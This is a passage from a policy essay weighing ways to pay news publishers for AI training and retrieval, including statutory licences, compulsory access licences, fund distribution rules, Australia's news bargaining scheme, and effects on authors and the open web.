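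Macpherson and Tumadóttir write that AI companies have consistently lobbied against data disclosure laws, arguing that these would reveal trade secrets and violate free speech. A list of training sources may well help a competitor, but a fund needs only records of how often each publisher's work appears in answers, and a regulator could audit these without publishing them. Without an audit, the fund would have to rely on AI companies to report figures like the 0.001 percent in the example.

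Nobody can yet reliably trace answers to training data, so the institute's fourth remedy would have to apply only to retrieval at first. A fund could set aside part of its money for training and divide it among publishers using a cruder measure, such as how many journalists each employs. Canada already divides Google's money largely this way. Payments would then depend on the cost of reporting instead of its popularity, which would benefit a town with a good but little-read newspaper.

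How much of the money such outlets get depends on the inclusion rules. Suppose the $500 million fund guaranteed every eligible outlet at least $5,000, and 20,000 outlets had no recorded uses. The guarantee would cost $100 million, a fifth of the fund, leaving less for other publishers. It would also attract websites that exist only to collect the money, so someone would have to decide what counts as a news outlet, and many journalists would be uncomfortable if the government did that.

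Australia offers a practical model. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) reports that the government will add a 20 percent loading for regional journalists, small and medium-sized publishers and media that serve underrepresented communities when it shares out the charge. If this applied to an outlet's entire payment, A$100,000 would become A$120,000. Grants are also available to publishers with revenue below A$150,000 a year.

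In early August the government lowered the cap on one outlet's share of a platform's charge from 25 percent to 17 percent. The large publishers Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the companies with the most journalists, and within days the government restored the 25 percent cap. Any statutory fund for AI would probably face the same lobbying.

### The House of Lords and the European Parliament

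In the Brookings essay, Radsch calls the institute's conclusions "strikingly convergent" with those of a House of Lords committee's report and Peukert's study for the European Parliament. The conclusions converge on what the problem is, but not on how to fix it.

The Lords committee wants the British government to rule out any copyright exception for AI training and to concentrate on licensing, transparency and enforcement. Newspapers could then refuse to let AI companies train on their work. Peukert recommends a statutory licence as the main system, with a regulator setting the royalties. This would let an AI company that paid the official rate use a newspaper's work even if the publisher objected.

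Radsch combines the two by requiring consent until a statutory licence exists and allowing publishers to opt out afterwards. This is coherent, but the opt-out partly conflicts with Peukert's reason for a statutory licence, which is that every AI developer should have access to the same material. If News Corp opted out, a developer that couldn't afford a licence from it would lose access to its material.

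Neither document binds a government. The European Parliament passed a resolution in March 2026 that calls widespread copyright violations by AI companies a clear breach of creators' fundamental rights, but only the European Commission can propose EU laws. In Britain, the competition regulator's June order let publishers opt out of Google's AI features but gave them no right to payment. The Australian parliament passed a payment law that leaves out AI companies. So far, governments have been more willing to regulate Google's search engine than to set a price for AI training.

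### The economic case for equal access

Peukert argues in ProMarket for a statutory licence more on grounds of competition than of fairness to publishers. If separate deals give the best archives to a few rich AI companies, their models improve, they attract more users and they can afford even more content. Large publishers also gain, because only they have the staff to negotiate, so the market becomes more concentrated among both AI companies and publishers.

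Under Peukert's system, a developer would get a blanket licence to train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. A body like the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some American music rates, would adjust the fee as evidence emerged about how much different types of data improve models. Collecting societies would distribute the money. Valuing data by type avoids the unsolved problem of tracing a model's answer to one newspaper, but the societies would still need a rule for dividing the share that goes to news. Peukert discloses that two German societies, VG WORT and GEMA, represent his own rights.

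Kristelia García, also writing in ProMarket, proposes a less intrusive "compulsory access license" that would apply only after an exclusive deal. A publisher could sell exclusive rights to one AI company for about six months. After that, every other AI company could buy the same content at a rate set by law, and the publisher couldn't refuse. The rate would deliberately be somewhat worse than the publisher could get in a healthy market. Economists call this a penalty default, a rule unattractive enough that people negotiate to avoid it. A publisher could avoid the legal rate by selling to several AI companies from the start.

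García's licence is cleverly designed, but the problem it addresses may be rare. Rob Kelly found that most deals between AI companies and publishers are non-exclusive, whereas García describes them as exclusive and cites News Corp's contract with OpenAI. News Corp has since reportedly sold content to Meta as well. The licence would therefore seldom take effect, and it would not help a local newspaper that has no deal. It would still be a useful safeguard against future exclusive contracts, impose little burden, and work easily alongside Peukert's licence or a private collective.

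### The danger of a wrong rate

A regulator can easily get the price wrong. The rates discussed here range from the 1 percent in the example to Mather's 35 percent, and there is no market price to check them against. If the rate is too high, AI companies will pass the cost on to users or offer fewer products in that country. If it is too low, publishers can lose money in private deals as well as from the fund, because the official rate becomes the starting point for negotiations. A newspaper chain with 0.1 percent of uses would get $500,000 from the $500 million fund. An AI company that knows this has little reason to offer much more, even if the chain's articles are worth $2 million.

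American music licensing is a cautionary example for collective licensing. Lenard and White (2016) describe it as arcane and heavily regulated. According to NYU Stern's *Digitization Offers Prospect for Music Licensing Reform*, they argue that regulators control prices because a few collecting societies dominate, and that these controls then keep those societies in place. They favour moving away from collective licensing because digital technology makes it easier for buyers and sellers to deal directly.

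TollBit and Cloudflare are roughly the kind of technology Lenard and White had in mind, and small publishers have earned very little through them so far. Their argument could still be right, because cheap scraping also undercuts those marketplaces. A government could try to stop unlicensed scraping first and set a price only if most publishers still earned nothing. That would take time, and a newspaper losing a third of its search visitors may not be able to wait.

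Some also fear that a licence would protect the largest AI companies from competition. To prevent this, lawmakers could exempt small companies as well as basing the fee on revenue. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that the strictest duties should apply only to companies above a certain size, as they do under EU rules for very large online platforms. Such an exemption would cost the fund little. If the exempt startups together earned $1 billion of the $50 billion, the fund would lose $10 million, or 2 percent.

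### Whether the money reaches authors

Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argues in an October 2026 paper that fees paid to publishers don't necessarily reach the people who wrote the articles (Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Authors usually sign their economic rights over to publishers, record labels or studios, so stronger copyright can enrich those companies while "leaving creators themselves with little or nothing", even though politicians often defend payment as a human right of creators.

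Izyumenko points out that this human right protects what authors earn from their own work, and that a company which bought the copyright can't automatically claim it. The paper considers two fixes, a general AI levy to support culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator, and finds weaknesses in both. A levy could easily fund new projects by people whose work no AI company ever used. Payments to every creator would be tiny, since by Sag's arithmetic each claimant would get 50 cents from a billion-dollar fund.

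How serious this is for news depends on the purpose of the payment. If the aim is to keep reporters employed, paying their newspaper makes sense as long as it spends the money on reporting. An ordinary licence doesn't require this. A publisher could pay out its $50 million as dividends and lay off staff in the same year. Sharing the money among publishers according to how many journalists each employs gives them some reason not to cut jobs. Freelancers would still get nothing unless their contracts or the law gave them a share, and the institute's third tier includes individual journalists.

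### What licensing could do to the open web

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the open-access groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, object for a different reason. They fear that the new exchange between AI companies and publishers will benefit both and shut out everyone else. AI companies use exclusive contracts to lock up valuable data, a practice the two call "extractive enclosure", and publishers respond by blocking crawlers. Blocking also affects people outside the dispute, such as a library archiving local news or a researcher studying how newspapers covered an election.

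Some of the institute's remedies would further restrict access to archived news. If the law required every bot to obey robots.txt, a newspaper that blocked all unknown crawlers to keep out AI companies would also legally bar the Internet Archive. Higher prices for licensed content would give publishers another reason to close their archives.

A statutory licence could give publishers less reason to block AI systems, because a publisher that gets paid for every recorded use earns more when those systems can read its pages. Marketplaces and direct deals don't have this effect, because the price depends on the seller's ability to refuse. Lawmakers could also exempt libraries, archives and non-commercial researchers from the fee and from any ban on crawling. The fund would lose almost nothing, because these groups would owe very little under a fee based on AI revenue.
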